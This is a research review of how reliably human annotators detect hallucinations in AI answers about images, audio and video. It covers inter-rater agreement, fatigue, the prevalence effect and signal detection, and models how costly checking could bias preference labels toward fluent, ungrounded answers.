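The annotators were mostly European university students, 12 for each language except French, which had 11 after one dropped out. They earned about €15 an hour, and each checked about 1,250 answers in a month. Three annotators checked each answer and marked any words the photo didn't support. They also checked 18,400 answers by five AI models. The researchers drew half of these at random and used another model to select the rest, aiming for a more even mix of error types.

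Annotators sometimes marked nothing in an answer where the writer had deliberately planted an error, and they often labeled an invention as a wrong description or the reverse. A minimum miss rate can be estimated from the agreement figures. On whether an answer contained any error at all, alpha was 0.57 for the human-written answers. Mickus and colleagues used a version of alpha that fixes chance agreement at 50 percent, so 0.57 means that two annotators disagreed on 21.5 percent of the answers. Every answer had an intended error, so in each disagreement the annotator who marked nothing had missed it. The average miss rate was therefore at least 11 percent. The actual rate is higher if two annotators sometimes missed the same error or marked the wrong words.

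Some of these misses may be differences of opinion. The researchers point out that what counts as a hallucination is often subjective, even with written rules. Their rules told annotators to mark any fact that the photo couldn't confirm, and people will disagree about what a photo can confirm. For example, annotators were supposed to mark "a beach in Thailand" for a generic tropical beach, but accept "a street in Paris" if the Eiffel Tower was in view.

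Agreement was lower for answers that models had written. Alpha was 0.46 for the selected answers and 0.41 for the random ones.

| Answers by | Alpha | Language | Alpha |
|---|---:|---|---:|
| Gemma 3 | 0.50 | Chinese | 0.50 |
| InternVL3 | 0.49 | English | 0.47 |
| MiniCPM-V 4.5 | 0.47 | Italian | 0.46 |
| LLaVA-NeXT | 0.43 | French | 0.32 |
| Qwen3-VL | 0.30 | | |

The figures for languages are hard to interpret because each language had its own annotators. French may have scored low because of the answers, the translated questions or the eleven people who checked them. The models are easier to compare because the same people checked all five. Annotators agreed less on every model's answers than on the human-written ones. This matters for tests that use planted errors, because a rater's score on those may overstate how well they do on real ones. Writers tend to plant one clear mistake per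 answer, whereas a model's own mistakes can be vaguer or hard to separate from one another.

Annotators also disagreed about where an error was. One model, asked what a black sheep was doing, replied that it was grazing with its head down. All three annotators called this a hallucination, but one marked four short phrases, another marked two longer passages and the third marked the entire answer. Their agreement is enough for a developer who only needs to know whether the answer is hallucinated, but one who wants to train a model on the exact words at fault has three different labels.

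### Choosing the image that fits

In the human study for *Prototypicality Bias Reveals Blindspots in Multimodal Evaluation Metrics* (Roy, Bhatia and Eger, 2026), six annotators judged 900 pairs of generated images, each pair with a short prompt. One image matched the prompt but showed an unusual example, such as a penguin for "a bird". The other showed a more typical example, such as a robin, but got one detail wrong, perhaps putting the tree stump in front of the bird instead of behind it. Annotators could choose either image or call a tie, and the instructions warned them not to favour an image for looking typical or attractive.

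The human majority vote picked the correct image for 91 percent of animal pairs, 86 percent of pairs showing people and 82 percent of object pairs. Existing automatic scoring methods did much worse. GPT-5, an OpenAI model from 2025, chose correctly for 51 to 56 percent of pairs. A scoring model that the researchers trained on pairs of the same kind was more accurate than the human majority in every category, at 91 to 98 percent. Single annotators were probably less accurate than the majority, because voting corrects some individual mistakes.

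Agreement between pairs of annotators averaged 0.681 and ranged from 0.405 to 0.874 on a weighted form of kappa, which counts opposite choices as a larger disagreement than one annotator choosing an answer and the other calling a tie. Had the study used only two of its six annotators, the reported agreement could have been anywhere from modest to excellent. Annotators agreed more about objects than about people (0.691 against 0.648), but the majority judgment was correct less often for objects.

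Some of the annotators' apparent mistakes may be errors in the answer key. AI models generated the images, and two other models checked whether each image matched its description. In a separate test on 900 images, a trained person disagreed with those checks 14 percent of the time. If an image marked correct shows three stones when the prompt asked for two, an annotator who rightly rejects it is scored as wrong.

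The task also made checking easy. Both images were visible, the prompt was one sentence, and the annotators knew that details such as counts and positions mattered. They were judging images against text, whereas checking an answer about an image means judging text against the image. The results show that careful people can resist a plausible but wrong option when looking takes a few seconds, but not whether they would do so if looking took half an hour.

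### Sound and video

Checking a transcript against a recording is similar to checking an answer about audio. For *HALAS* (Barański, Jasiński and colleagues, 2026), ten professional annotators listened to clips from company earnings calls and marked any transcribed words that had no counterpart in the audio. The transcripts came from seven speech-recognition models, and the clips were those on which the models disagreed most. Two annotators worked on each clip, and a third settled their differences.

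The first two annotators reached a kappa of 0.87, higher than almost any pair in the image study by Roy and colleagues. So people can judge audio consistently, at least when the clip lasts a few seconds and they know exactly which words to listen for. The researchers also removed clips with no speech or with several people talking at once. Even so, the third annotator marked 14 percent of the examples as inaudible.

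The recordings came with reference transcripts, which would normally serve as the answer key. Annotators frequently reported that these were wrong, and the third annotator had to recheck all of them. The image caption annotations in *HalDec-Bench* did better in a similar check. In a sample of 539 sentences, 97 percent of the annotations were correct, so even a perfect rater would score only 97 percent against them.

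Chen, Mahmood and Dras (2026), in *Can We Trust Video Hallucination Detectors?*, planted 2,000 errors in answers and captions about video clips that mostly lasted around 50 seconds. Two workers agreed on the type of error 96.6 percent of the time, with a kappa of 0.962. However, they were sorting errors, which is easier than noticing them. A person can tell from the wording that changing "two dogs" to "three dogs" makes a counting error. Islam and Song's test on long video collections comes closer to measuring accuracy, because people chose the intended answer over an altered one in 93 percent of the pairs they judged.

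More evidence can raise agreement among raters even when nothing shows that they became more accurate. In *CREMD*, Baek, Cao and Blackwell (2026) asked 23 people to label the emotions of dogs in 923 short clips. The clips showed the dog alone without sound, the whole scene without sound, or the whole scene with sound. The researchers measured agreement as the share of votes for the most popular emotion, without correcting for chance. Median agreement rose from 0.69 with the dog alone to 0.71 with the whole scene and 0.75 with the scene and sound.

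The first increase was statistically significant (p = 0.008) and the second wasn't (p = 0.173). Only 119 of the clips had sound, and these disproportionately showed intense emotions, often with growling, so they might have produced higher agreement even with the sound off. Nobody knows what the dogs felt, so a viewer who sees a toy in the frame and switches from "neutral" to "happy" may be using good evidence or following a stereotype that the other viewers share.

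Baek and colleagues were surprised that people without dogs agreed with each other more than dog owners did, with medians of 0.80 and 0.69. They suggest that owners read more into a dog's expression, and caution that higher consistency doesn't necessarily mean better perception. The difference could also come from group size, since there were 7 non-owners and 16 owners. Agreement was measured as the share of votes for the top label, which tends to be higher in a small group and is always 1 for a single person who gives one label. Men also agreed more than women, and professionals more than non-professionals, and in both cases the group that agreed more was smaller.

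### Why the figures don't compare across media

Agreement between raters varies hugely within each medium, depending on what they have to decide, so these studies don't support ranking text, images, audio and video by how well raters agree.

Agreement on text-only tasks ranges from almost none to almost perfect. For *Halluscoring 2026* (2026), a competition in detecting hallucinations, two annotators compared models' answers with verified reference answers and supporting evidence. Their kappa was between 0.94 and 0.98 for each of 17 models. The emoji ratings, also a text task, had an alpha of 0.014.

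*Real-World Summarization* (2025) describes a text task in which checking was harder. Crowd workers marked errors in summaries, and only 24 percent of them passed the attention checks. When experts reviewed a sample of the marked passages, slightly over half contained no error. The researchers suspect that the source texts were too long and that workers marked information as false when they couldn't find it quickly. The difficulty of checking seems to have led workers to mark errors that weren't there, rather than approve whatever read well. These false alarms may depend on the instructions, since people asked to mark errors will tend to mark something.

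| Medium | Study | What raters judged | Raters per item | Result |
|---|---|---|---:|---|
| Text | *Halluscoring 2026* | Answers against a verified key | 2 | Kappa 0.94–0.98 |
| Text | Sadab and Sakhawat | How well emojis fit a sentence | 3 | Alpha 0.014 |
| Image | Mickus and colleagues | Whether an answer has an ungrounded claim | 3 | Alpha 0.41–0.57 |
| Image | Roy and colleagues | Which image fits a prompt | 6 | Mean weighted kappa 0.68 |
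| Audio | Barański and colleagues | Which transcribed words are invented | 2 | Kappa 0.87 |
| Audio | Broukhim and colleagues | How good a spoken reply is | about 9 | Single-rater ICC 0.31 |
| Video | Chen, Mahmood and Dras | The type of a planted error | 2 | Kappa 0.96 |
| Video | Baek and colleagues | A dog's emotion | mostly 8 or more | Top label's share of votes 0.69–0.75 |

The last column mixes measures with different meanings. A kappa of 0.68 and a 68 percent share of votes aren't the same amount of agreement, and an ICC depends on both how much the answers differ and how consistent the raters are. The raters range from professional transcript checkers to students and members of the public. The evidence includes photographs and clips of a few seconds, and none of the tasks in the table required anyone to search a long recording.

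A fair comparison would have three groups of similar raters check the same planted errors, one group against a transcript, one against an audio recording and one against a film of the same event, and would score all of them against one answer key. Broukhim and colleagues kept the words constant across two media but had no answer key. Mickus and colleagues could use the intended errors as a key, but they studied only images.

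## Fatigue, practice and reduced effort

A rater's accuracy can change within a session. Most people get faster as they judge more answers, but their times alone don't show whether they have become better at checking or have stopped checking.

### Four ways a rater can change

Suppose a rater checks 100 answers about short recordings, taking a minute on each of the first ten and 40 seconds on each of the last ten. The rater may have sped up through practice, by learning the replay controls and what mistakes usually sound like, while still catching as many as before. Or the rater may have reduced their effort by playing only the opening of each recording.

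Raters may also speed up because mistakes are rare. After 30 answers without one, a rater expects the next answer to be fine and stops searching sooner. Psychologists call the resulting rise in misses the prevalence effect. Fatigue instead tends to slow raters down, and it makes them less able to notice mistakes despite trying as hard as before.

| Cause | Time per answer | Mistakes caught | Correct claims marked as wrong | When it appears |
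|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fatigue | Same or longer | Fewer, mainly subtle ones | Same or more | After long work, until the rater rests |
| Practice | Shorter | Same or more | Same or fewer | Early, then levels off |
| Reduced effort | Shorter | Fewer, even obvious ones | Usually fewer | At any time, mainly when checking is slow |
| Prevalence effect | Shorter when the rater finds nothing | Fewer | Fewer | Whenever mistakes are rare, even for a fresh rater |

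These patterns are idealised, and several causes can act at once. Practice and reduced effort can't be distinguished from a log of times, or from agreement between raters, because raters who all stop listening may still choose the same answers.

Planted errors separate these effects, since the researcher knows which answers contain a mistake and can count how many a rater catches early and late in the session. Obvious mistakes are particularly useful. If an answer mentions a barking dog and the recording contains only a siren, a tired rater who listens will still notice, but one who never plays the recording won't. To detect the prevalence effect, the researcher has to make mistakes common in some batches and rare in others. Some answers must contain no mistakes, so the researcher can measure how often the rater marks a correct claim as wrong.

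### Noticing less or reporting less

Psychologists have studied declining attention since the 1940s, mostly by asking people to watch or listen for a rare, brief signal. *The vigilance decrement* (2025), a review of this research, includes results from three laboratories where people detected 67 to 85 percent of signals at the start of a watch and about 50 to 75 percent by the end.

A person who reports fewer signals may have become worse at noticing them or more reluctant to report them. Signal detection theory separates the two using the hit rate *H* (here, the share of mistakes a rater catches) and the false alarm rate *F* (the share of correct claims a rater marks as wrong). Sensitivity, the ability to tell one from the other, is

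$$d' = z(H) - z(F)$$

where *z* converts a rate into a position on the standard normal curve, so that 50 percent becomes 0 and 84 percent becomes about 1. In the invented example below, a rater starts by catching 80 percent of mistakes and ends by catching 60 percent, for three different reasons.

| | Mistakes caught | Correct claims marked as wrong | *d′* |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| At the start | 80% | 10% | 2.12 |
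| Later, more reluctant to report | 60% | 3% | 2.13 |
| Later, less able to notice | 60% | 10% | 1.53 |
| Later, approves a quarter of claims without looking | 60% | 7.5% | 1.69 |

The reluctant rater's sensitivity hasn't fallen. The rater who skips a quarter of the claims appears less sensitive, but judges the claims they do check as well as before. *The vigilance decrement* describes the same difficulty with inattention, which reduces both hits and false alarms and is therefore hard to distinguish from a mixture of reluctance and lost sensitivity.

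Researchers still disagree about how much sensitivity people really lose. See and colleagues (1995) combined 138 experimental conditions from 42 studies and found an average fall in sensitivity of 0.73, in units based on the variability of the scores. They concluded that such losses were much more common than earlier researchers had believed. Thomson and colleagues objected in 2016 that many recent tasks produce almost no false alarms. When people in these tasks become more reluctant to report a target, their hits fall but their false alarms have almost no room to fall, so the formula gives a lower sensitivity even if their actual sensitivity hasn't changed.

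Thomson and colleagues tested this by asking people to spot words for four-legged animals. One group saw mostly names of objects, plus some names of other animals as lures, which drew more false alarms. When the researchers compared only the responses to targets and lures, they found that people had become more reluctant to respond but no worse at telling the two apart. Other psychologists disputed the argument, partly because it left out much of the earlier research.

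McCarley and Yamani (2021) varied the strength of the signal, because lost sensitivity should make people miss mainly weak signals, whereas lapses of attention should make them miss strong ones too. They found lower sensitivity, more reluctance to report a signal and more lapses. When another team applied the method to a large dataset, however, they found evidence for lapses rather than lost sensitivity. *Criterion shifts, not declines in sensitivity, characterize the vigilance decrement* (Skinner, Cook and colleagues, 2026) also attributes the decline in its task to reluctance. Raters could therefore miss more mistakes late in a session even if they are still just as able to notice them.

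The psychologist Donald Broadbent reviewed this research in 1971 and concluded that detection doesn't decline when the signal stays in place. Lapses of attention probably do more harm when raters check audio and video, because a photo stays on the screen until the rater has finished with it, whereas a sound is gone unless the rater replays it. In Mackworth's original experiments, a telephone call, a half-hour break or feedback on performance reduced or removed the decline, but urging people to pay attention had no effect.

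### Radiologists before and after work

The clearest evidence of fatigue comes from a medical task that resembles checking an image. Krupinski and colleagues (2010) asked 20 radiologists and 20 trainees to look for fractures in 60 bone examinations, before and after a day of clinical work. *Fatigue in radiology* reports that their accuracy, measured as the area under the curve, fell from 0.885 to 0.852. The area under the curve is the chance that a reader finds a randomly chosen fracture case more suspicious than a randomly chosen healthy one.

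The readers also became slower late in the day. On a subset of the images, eye tracking showed that they viewed images for longer and took longer to first look at the fracture (*Human Factors and Human-Computer Considerations in Teleradiology and Telepathology*). Slower and less accurate work fits fatigue better than reduced effort. The prevalence effect can't explain the change, since half the cases contained fractures on both occasions.

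The fall of 0.033 is modest for a full working day, and the researchers didn't test whether the people who felt most tired lost the most accuracy. *Error and discrepancy in radiology* reports that trainees declined more than experienced radiologists, and that studies from the 1970s and 1980s conflict. A later experiment found a similar decline in detecting lung nodules on CT scans. Krupinski, Berbaum and colleagues suggest in *Do Long Radiology Workdays Affect Nodule Detection in Dynamic CT Interpretation?* that actively working with the display may reduce the effect.

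The order of the cases matters in such studies. *Retrospective Review of the Drop in Observer Detection Performance Over Time* notes that the fracture study presented 30 easier cases and then 30 harder ones. Comparing the two halves of one sitting would have made the effect of harder cases look like fatigue. Comparing whole sittings avoids this problem. A researcher who plants errors can also avoid it by mixing easy and hard ones throughout the session.

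### When mistakes are rare

*Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect* describes a simulated baggage-screening task in which Wolfe and colleagues reduced the share of bags containing a target from 50 to 1 percent. People missed 30 percent of targets at the lower rate, up from 7 percent.

The same problem could affect raters as models improve. At Wolfe's rates, raters checking 1,000 answers would miss 35 mistakes if 500 of the answers contained one, and 3 if 10 did. With the better model, raters would miss fewer mistakes in total but a larger share of those it makes. These rates come from searches for objects, so they can't be used to predict how many false claims a rater would miss.

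Raters may miss an unusual kind of mistake even when mistakes in general are common. The Association for Psychological Science's *Super Rare Items Are Most Likely to Be Missed* describes a baggage-screening game in which players found 92 percent of the illegal items that appeared more than 1 percent of the time, but only 27 percent of those that appeared less than 0.15 percent of the time. Raters used to seeing invented objects might similarly overlook the one answer that attributes a remark to the wrong speaker.

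Haste may explain part of the prevalence effect. *Rare targets are rarely missed in correctable search* (2007) argues that people respond faster when targets are rare, and that they can readily correct many of the resulting misses. *Low prevalence targets are primarily missed due to mind wandering* instead proposes that people disengage more often when there is little to find. If that is right, the prevalence effect overlaps with lapses of attention, and raters would miss obvious mistakes as well as subtle ones.

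Making people take longer doesn't reliably help. *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* (Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues, 2026) reviews earlier attempts to reduce the effect, including a forced delay before responding and live feedback on which parts of a display the searcher hadn't looked at. Neither eliminated it. Requiring raters to play a recording to the end might therefore not eliminate it either.

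Changing the question worked better. The effect disappeared when people picked the item that most resembled the target, instead of saying whether a target was present. It returned when they then had to decide whether the item they had picked was a target. Asking a rater "Which claim is most likely to be wrong?" might similarly direct their search, but they would still have to decide whether that claim is wrong.

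Becker and colleagues reduced the effect by adding extra targets. In their first experiment, 102 students searched for a letter T among shapes resembling an L. The T appeared in 10 percent of 250 ordinary trials. Some students also received 50 extra trials that all contained a T and were followed by feedback, while others received a separate block of 50 trials, half of which contained a T. Both groups found more of the targets in the ordinary trials than without the additions. They also took longer to decide that there was no target (2.99 seconds instead of 2.76).

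Later experiments suggested that the extra trials worked by making targets seem more common, and that they helped mainly with targets resembling the added ones. This complicates the use of planted errors, because they raise the error rate that raters see. With the 50 scattered targets, a T appeared in 75 of 300 trials, or 25 percent. A developer who plants mistakes that often will probably overestimate how well raters catch the same mistakes in ordinary work. Planting fewer reduces the distortion, but the developer then needs more ratings to measure accuracy precisely.

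### One hundred clips in 30 minutes

Shahriari, Hashky and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison of Text-Based Inputs for Human-in-the-Loop Feedback*, tracked 149 people as they checked descriptions of up to 100 short video clips, with a strict limit of 30 minutes. Each clip came with a statement such as "A person puts a pile of clothes on the floor". Half the statements were correct, 25 percent contained one error, 15 percent contained two and 10 percent were entirely wrong.

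Each person used one of four methods throughout: answering yes or no to whether the statement was accurate, selecting the words that were wrong, replacing those words, or responding in free text. The researchers removed 13 people whose average quality score was below 60 percent, leaving 136, with 31 to 35 using each method.

Yes/no answers were fastest, followed by error selection. Error correction and free text were slowest, with no significant difference between them overall. People got faster with every method, mostly between the first 25 clips and the next 25 (Cohen's *d* = 2.24). Cohen's *d* expresses the difference between two averages in standard deviations. Shahriari and colleagues analysed ranked data because the raw data didn't suit standard tests, so their *d* values can't be converted directly into seconds or points.

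Quality was steady for the first three quarters of the session, then fell in the last quarter, which was worse than each of the others (*d* ≈ 1.1). Free text started with the highest quality but fell the most (*d* = 2.03 between the first and last quarters), ending below both error selection and error correction. People writing free text also sped up in the last quarter, finishing faster than those correcting individual words.

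Early in the session, people worked faster without losing quality, which looks like a practice effect. The last quarter needs a different explanation. The prevalence effect is unlikely because errors were common in the task overall. Shahriari and colleagues suggest fatigue, boredom and disengagement, but the time limit is a simpler explanation. People had 30 minutes to review 100 clips, or 18 seconds per clip including typing. Those who had fallen behind had a reason to rush at the end, and people writing free text had been among the slowest earlier on.

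Some people also seem not to have reached the last quarter. The degrees of freedom in the statistical tests, which depend on the amount of data, are about 30 lower than they would be if all 136 people had contributed to every quarter. If careful people ran out of time, average quality could fall even if everyone who remained worked as well as before.

The quality score combines accuracy with detail. For every method except yes/no, the researchers divided a statement into parts, such as the person, action, object and place, and gave a point for each part a participant handled correctly. In the correction and free-text groups, adding correct details could raise the score above 1. Part of the steep fall for free text may therefore have come from participants no longer volunteering details rather than missing more errors.

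A person could also earn points without checking. If one part of a four-part statement is wrong, approving the statement unchanged earns 0.75 for leaving the other three parts alone. If every statement had four parts, someone who approved them all would average about 76 percent and pass the 60 percent cut-off. Someone in the yes/no group who always answered yes would average 50 percent and fail. Because the cut-off was much stricter for yes/no than for the other methods, comparing their quality scores directly could be misleading.

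The main analysis left out clips with correct statements, where people had nothing to fix. The overall trends held when Shahriari and colleagues put these clips back, but they didn't report separate rates of missed errors and false alarms, so it is impossible to tell whether people noticed fewer errors or approved more statements. The participants had a median age of 20 and received extra course credit, so they were probably mostly students. Professional raters may behave differently over half an hour, and they certainly work for longer than that.

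### When the test includes the feedback

In a second experiment, Shahriari and colleagues used the feedback to fine-tune two video question-answering models, LLaVA-NeXT-Video and Video-LLaVA. They used 80 clips for training, 10 for adjusting the training and 10 for testing. Each model's task was to classify descriptions as matching or not matching their clips.

| Feedback | LLaVA-NeXT-Video | Video-LLaVA |
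|---|---:|---:|
| None | 40% | 40% |
| Yes/no | 80% | 65% |
| Error selection | 80% | 57% |
| Error correction | 84% | 68% |
| Free text | 90% | 75% |

The researchers also tried using a language model to turn the shorter feedback into full sentences. This helped with corrections, raising Video-LLaVA from 68 to 82 percent. When the feedback didn't say what was in the clip, Video-LLaVA did worse, falling from 57 to 39 percent with selected errors and from 65 to 26 percent with yes/no answers, because the language model often made up the missing description.

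Shahriari and colleagues conclude that detailed feedback trains more accurate models, but the prompt they describe includes the rater's feedback, placed between the description and the question. In their example of yes/no feedback, the model reads that the user was asked whether the description was correct and answered no. The right output is also no, so the model could succeed by copying the rater without using the video. The researchers don't mention removing the feedback for the test. If it was still there, the percentages measure how well a model can use a rater's verdict rather than how well it has learned to check a clip itself.

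The test is also very small, with only ten clips. Ten single judgements could not produce an accuracy of 83.6 percent, the unrounded result for corrections with LLaVA-NeXT-Video, so the researchers must have tested each clip with feedback from several people, which doesn't increase the number of videos. If each clip counts equally, getting one more wrong lowers accuracy by 10 percentage points, which is the whole gap between yes/no and free text for both models.

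### Steady ratings from faster raters

In Broukhim and colleagues' study of read and spoken replies, people worked faster as the session went on, but their average ratings barely changed. Each person rated up to 20 pairs, in sessions averaging 27 minutes for readers and 47 for listeners. The fitted trends imply that readers spent over 40 percent less time on the last trial than on the first, and listeners about a quarter less. Listeners had less room to speed up because they couldn't skip any part of a reply the first time they heard it. The researchers concluded that people had become more efficient and that sessions of up to an hour are viable.

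These results are compatible with those of Shahriari and colleagues, whose participants also got faster without losing quality for most of their session. Broukhim's participants judged far fewer items and had no comparable deadline, so they may not have reached the point where people start to rush or lose interest.

Average ratings can also stay steady while judgement gets worse. Suppose a rater gives the better of two replies 90 and the worse one 50 at the start of a session, but gives both 70 at the end. The average is 70 both times, but the later ratings no longer distinguish the better reply from the worse one. Broukhim and colleagues planted no mistakes after the opening attention test, so their data can't show whether someone who noticed a flaw in the second trial would still have noticed it in the nineteenth.

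In the follow-up group, where 10 of 22 listeners hardly varied their scores, the average obscured how much listeners differed. When the researchers divided the group by speed, the faster half's ratings showed no measurable difference between good and bad replies, while the slower half resembled the listeners in the main experiment. This shows that speed can be a warning sign, but because it compares fast people with slow people, it doesn't show anyone losing interest over time.

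### What replays and reading paths reveal

Developers rarely plant enough errors to track each rater, so they might look for signs of effort in what raters do before choosing. De Langis, Walker and colleagues (2025) studied this for text in *Tracing How Annotators Think*. They blurred 1,000 prompts and pairs of responses so that people had to move a mouse over the words to read them, which was a cheap substitute for using an eye tracker. Three people from a pool of 300 judged each pair.

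People reread some of the text in 54 percent of trials. They reread the response they eventually chose in 38 percent of trials and the one they rejected in 25 percent. Among those who reread anything, 74 percent read their chosen response last, as if to confirm the choice. People also skipped more words towards the end of a response, especially one they rejected. A false claim in the last sentence is therefore less likely to get a reader's attention than the same claim in the first.

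Long reading times were a poor sign of care. Pairs of people who disagreed spent longer on each word than pairs who agreed (338 milliseconds against 315) and switched between the responses more often, although rereading overall was more common among people who agreed. de Langis and colleagues interpret the long times and repeated switching as indecision. People read almost the same share of the words when they agreed (58 percent) as when they disagreed (57 percent). There was no answer key, so none of these signs has a proven link to accuracy.

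Replays are a natural equivalent for sound. After hearing both replies, listeners in the study by Broukhim and colleagues replayed the first in 23 percent of trials. They may have been checking a detail, or they may have forgotten what the reply said. A practised rater who knows what to listen for might replay less and still be more accurate.

Logs can show that a rater never reached the deciding evidence. If the deciding sound comes at 2:40 and the rater submits a judgement after playing only the first minute, the rater hasn't checked it. A developer can use such records to calculate an upper limit on the checking rate, the share of items on which a rater inspects the deciding evidence. The true rate may be lower, since a recording can play while the rater reads something else.

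Even eye tracking can't show whether someone noticed what they looked at. In the radiology study, readers looked at fractures that they then failed to report. Combining logs with planted errors makes this clearer. If a rater misses a planted error and never played the relevant passage, they didn't check it. If they played it and still missed the error, they were inattentive, too tired to notice it or unable to make it out. Checking more carefully might help an inattentive rater, but someone who can't make out the sound needs clearer evidence.

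## Whether costly checking favours fluent, ungrounded answers

The argument that costly checking favours fluent, ungrounded answers has four premises and a conclusion:

1. Raters check less often when checking takes more time or effort.
2. Raters who don't check judge an answer by its text.
3. Fluent, detailed text attracts them.
4. Ungrounded answers are often more fluent or detailed than grounded ones.
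5. Preference labels therefore favour ungrounded answers, and do so more when checking costs more.

### A model of one comparison

Suppose a rater compares a plain, true answer with a more fluent one that contains a false claim, like the two descriptions of the street photo. Let *q* be the checking rate, *a* the chance that a rater who checks picks the true answer, and *f* the chance that a rater who doesn't check picks the fluent, false one. The false answer then wins with probability

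$$P = q(1-a) + (1-q)f$$

The first term covers raters who check and still choose wrongly, and the second covers raters who don't check. If *a* and *f* are both above one half, the false answer wins most of the time whenever

$$q < \frac{f - \tfrac{1}{2}}{f + a - 1}$$

With *a* = 0.9 and *f* = 0.7, the threshold is 0.2/0.6, or one third. If raters check a fifth of the time, the false answer wins with probability 0.2 × 0.1 + 0.8 × 0.7 = 0.58. Developers often collect several ratings and take the majority, which makes the false answer more likely to win when the checking rate is below the threshold and less likely when it is above.

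| Checking rate | One rater picks the false answer | A majority of nine picks it |
|---:|---:|---:|
| 80% | 22% | 3% |
| 50% | 40% | 27% |
| 33⅓% | 50% | 50% |
| 20% | 58% | 69% |
| 0% | 70% | 90% |

With 25 raters who check a fifth of the time, the majority would be wrong almost 80 percent of the time.

These figures assume that raters choose independently and that every pair of answers has the same *P*, but real pairs differ. If each rater has a 90 percent chance of choosing the false answer in half the pairs and a 26 percent chance in the rest, the average is still 58 percent, but a majority of nine chooses the false answer only 53 percent of the time. The extra raters correct most of the wrong labels in the second half but make nearly all the labels in the first half wrong.

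The conclusion makes two claims that need different assumptions. The first is that *P* rises when raters check less. In the example, *P* rises by 6 percentage points when the checking rate falls by 10. It would still rise if *f* were 0.5, because raters who guess make more mistakes than raters who look. The second claim is that the false answer can win more than half the time, which requires either that *f* exceeds 0.5 or that raters who check are usually wrong. The argument therefore depends heavily on how much wording sways raters who don't look.

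Difficult evidence can also lower *a*. If a faint sound or a one-second glimpse reduces *a* to 0.7, the threshold rises from a third to a half.

### Do people check less when it costs more?

The best evidence that effortful checking favours fluent, ungrounded answers comes from experiments with mazes. *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* (Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues, 2022) reports five experiments in which a total of 731 people looked for the exit of a maze with help from a simulated AI. The AI was sometimes wrong, and in the first four experiments the researchers measured how often people accepted its wrong answers.

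On easy mazes, people accepted wrong answers about equally often with and without an explanation. On harder mazes, where solving the maze alone took much more effort than following the explanation, people given an explanation accepted fewer wrong answers. Explanations that were easier to follow reduced these mistakes further, as did a larger payment for correct answers. Vasconcelos and colleagues conclude that people weigh the effort of checking against its benefits, and that the habit of accepting wrong answers is avoidable.

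An easier explanation may also make an error more obvious, so people could catch more errors without checking more often. The payment experiment doesn't have this problem, because money changes the reason to check but not the evidence. However, none of the experiments measured which of two answers people preferred. The first four measured whether people accepted an AI's answer, and the fifth measured how much money different explanations were worth to them.

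Copying experiments directly measure how often people look at the original. In *Just-in-Time Encoding Into Visual Working Memory Is Contingent Upon Constant Availability*, Hoogerbrugge, Strauch and colleagues (2024) asked 23 people to copy an arrangement of six shapes from one side of a screen to the other. When the original was always visible, people looked at it a median of 7.66 times per trial. When the researchers hid it for about four of every six seconds, the median fell to 6.63. Interrupting access at all caused most of the drop, and longer interruptions made little further difference.

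In *Regulating Memory Use* (Zheng, Shen and colleagues, 2026), 60 participants placed an average of 1.41 items after each look when the original and the copy were five grid squares apart, and 1.58 when they were eight apart. In the experiments described in *Differential aspects of attention predict the depth of visual working memory encoding*, people had to wait 0.2, 1.5 or 3 seconds before the original appeared. Longer waits generally led people to look less.

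These effects are fairly small, but people copying shapes can't finish without looking, and in the study by Hoogerbrugge and colleagues a misplaced shape flashed red and flew back. A rater can submit a preference without opening the evidence and usually never learns that it was wrong. Watching a film also takes far longer than a three-second wait. Checking might therefore fall much further in rating work, though these experiments can't show by how much.

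An employer can discourage annotators from rushing. For *CapArena*, a set of human comparisons of image captions, Cheng, Song and colleagues (2025) discarded any judgement made in under five seconds. Their software also alerted a supervisor when an annotator was consistently faster than average. Annotators took an average of 142 seconds per comparison, which is plenty of time to look at a photo. The same supervision would be far more expensive for half-hour videos, because the developer would have to pay annotators to watch them.

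### What raters use besides the text

The second premise is close to true by definition, because a rater who hasn't inspected the evidence has little to go on except the question and the answers. But the rater may still know that a claim is implausible, or notice that an answer contradicts itself. For errors of that kind, *f* could be below one half, and raters would prefer the true answer more often than not even without inspecting the evidence. The argument is most worrying for plausible errors, such as a false claim that a bicycle is leaning against a lamp post.

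People do use an image when looking is easy. Jiang, Dale and Lu (2025), in *Understanding Human Heuristics in Context-Sensitive Image Captioning*, showed students 136 news photographs, each with one caption by a journalist at the broadcaster Voice of America and one by GPT-4V. In the first experiment, 192 students chose the caption they would use as a journalist. In the second, 186 other students chose the one they thought AI had written. Some students in each experiment also received the accompanying article.

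The researchers measured how well each caption matched its photo with CLIP, a model that scores how closely an image and a text are related. When this score rose by one standard deviation, the odds that a caption was the less preferred one fell by 21 percent, while the odds that students took it for AI writing changed by only 4 percent. The students seem to have relied on the photo when choosing a caption and mostly on the language when guessing its author.

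Caption length influenced preferences more than image match did. A caption that was one standard deviation longer had 35 percent lower odds of being the less preferred one, even though Jiang and colleagues had asked GPT-4V for about 25 words, the journalists' average. Image match also mattered less to students who had the article. They may have given the photo less attention, or they may have sensibly valued names and events that a photo can't show.

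Nobody scored these captions as true or false. A caption can have a high CLIP score because it mentions the right objects, even if it gets their positions wrong. The study shows that people combine image and text, at least when the image is in front of them, but it can't show how often a false caption beat a true one.

### The pull of length and confidence

For *CapArena*, graduate students in natural language processing made 6,522 comparisons between detailed captions by 14 models and by people. They had unusually clear instructions to reward precision and coverage of the important content, to penalise invented objects heavily, and not to treat longer captions as better. If two captions were of similar quality, a noticeably overlong one counted as worse.

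Even so, always picking the longer caption would have matched the annotators' verdicts in 58.5 percent of pairs, counting ties as a third possible verdict. That isn't far below the 68.3 percent agreement between two annotators on the same measure. GPT-4o, which saw the image, matched the annotators in 62.8 percent of pairs. In a separate check of 400 comparisons, Cheng and colleagues found that annotators agreed 78 percent of the time, and attributed the remaining disagreement to different views of what mattered in an image.

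The 58.5 percent can't be read as the size of a length bias, because annotators had to reward coverage and longer captions usually cover more. Length also predicted annotators' choices better when one caption came from a much stronger model (67.2 percent) than when the two models were closely matched (52.1 percent). This suggests that length predicted their choices partly because better models wrote more.

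In individual comparisons, annotators preferred a caption that mentioned a scrape along the side of a car to one that said the car had no apparent damage, because the scrape was there. They rejected a caption that inferred from some parked cars that a dealership had a large inventory. Careful raters who look can evidently reward true detail and penalise speculation, but the published comparisons don't separate the two often enough to show how many invented details raters accepted.

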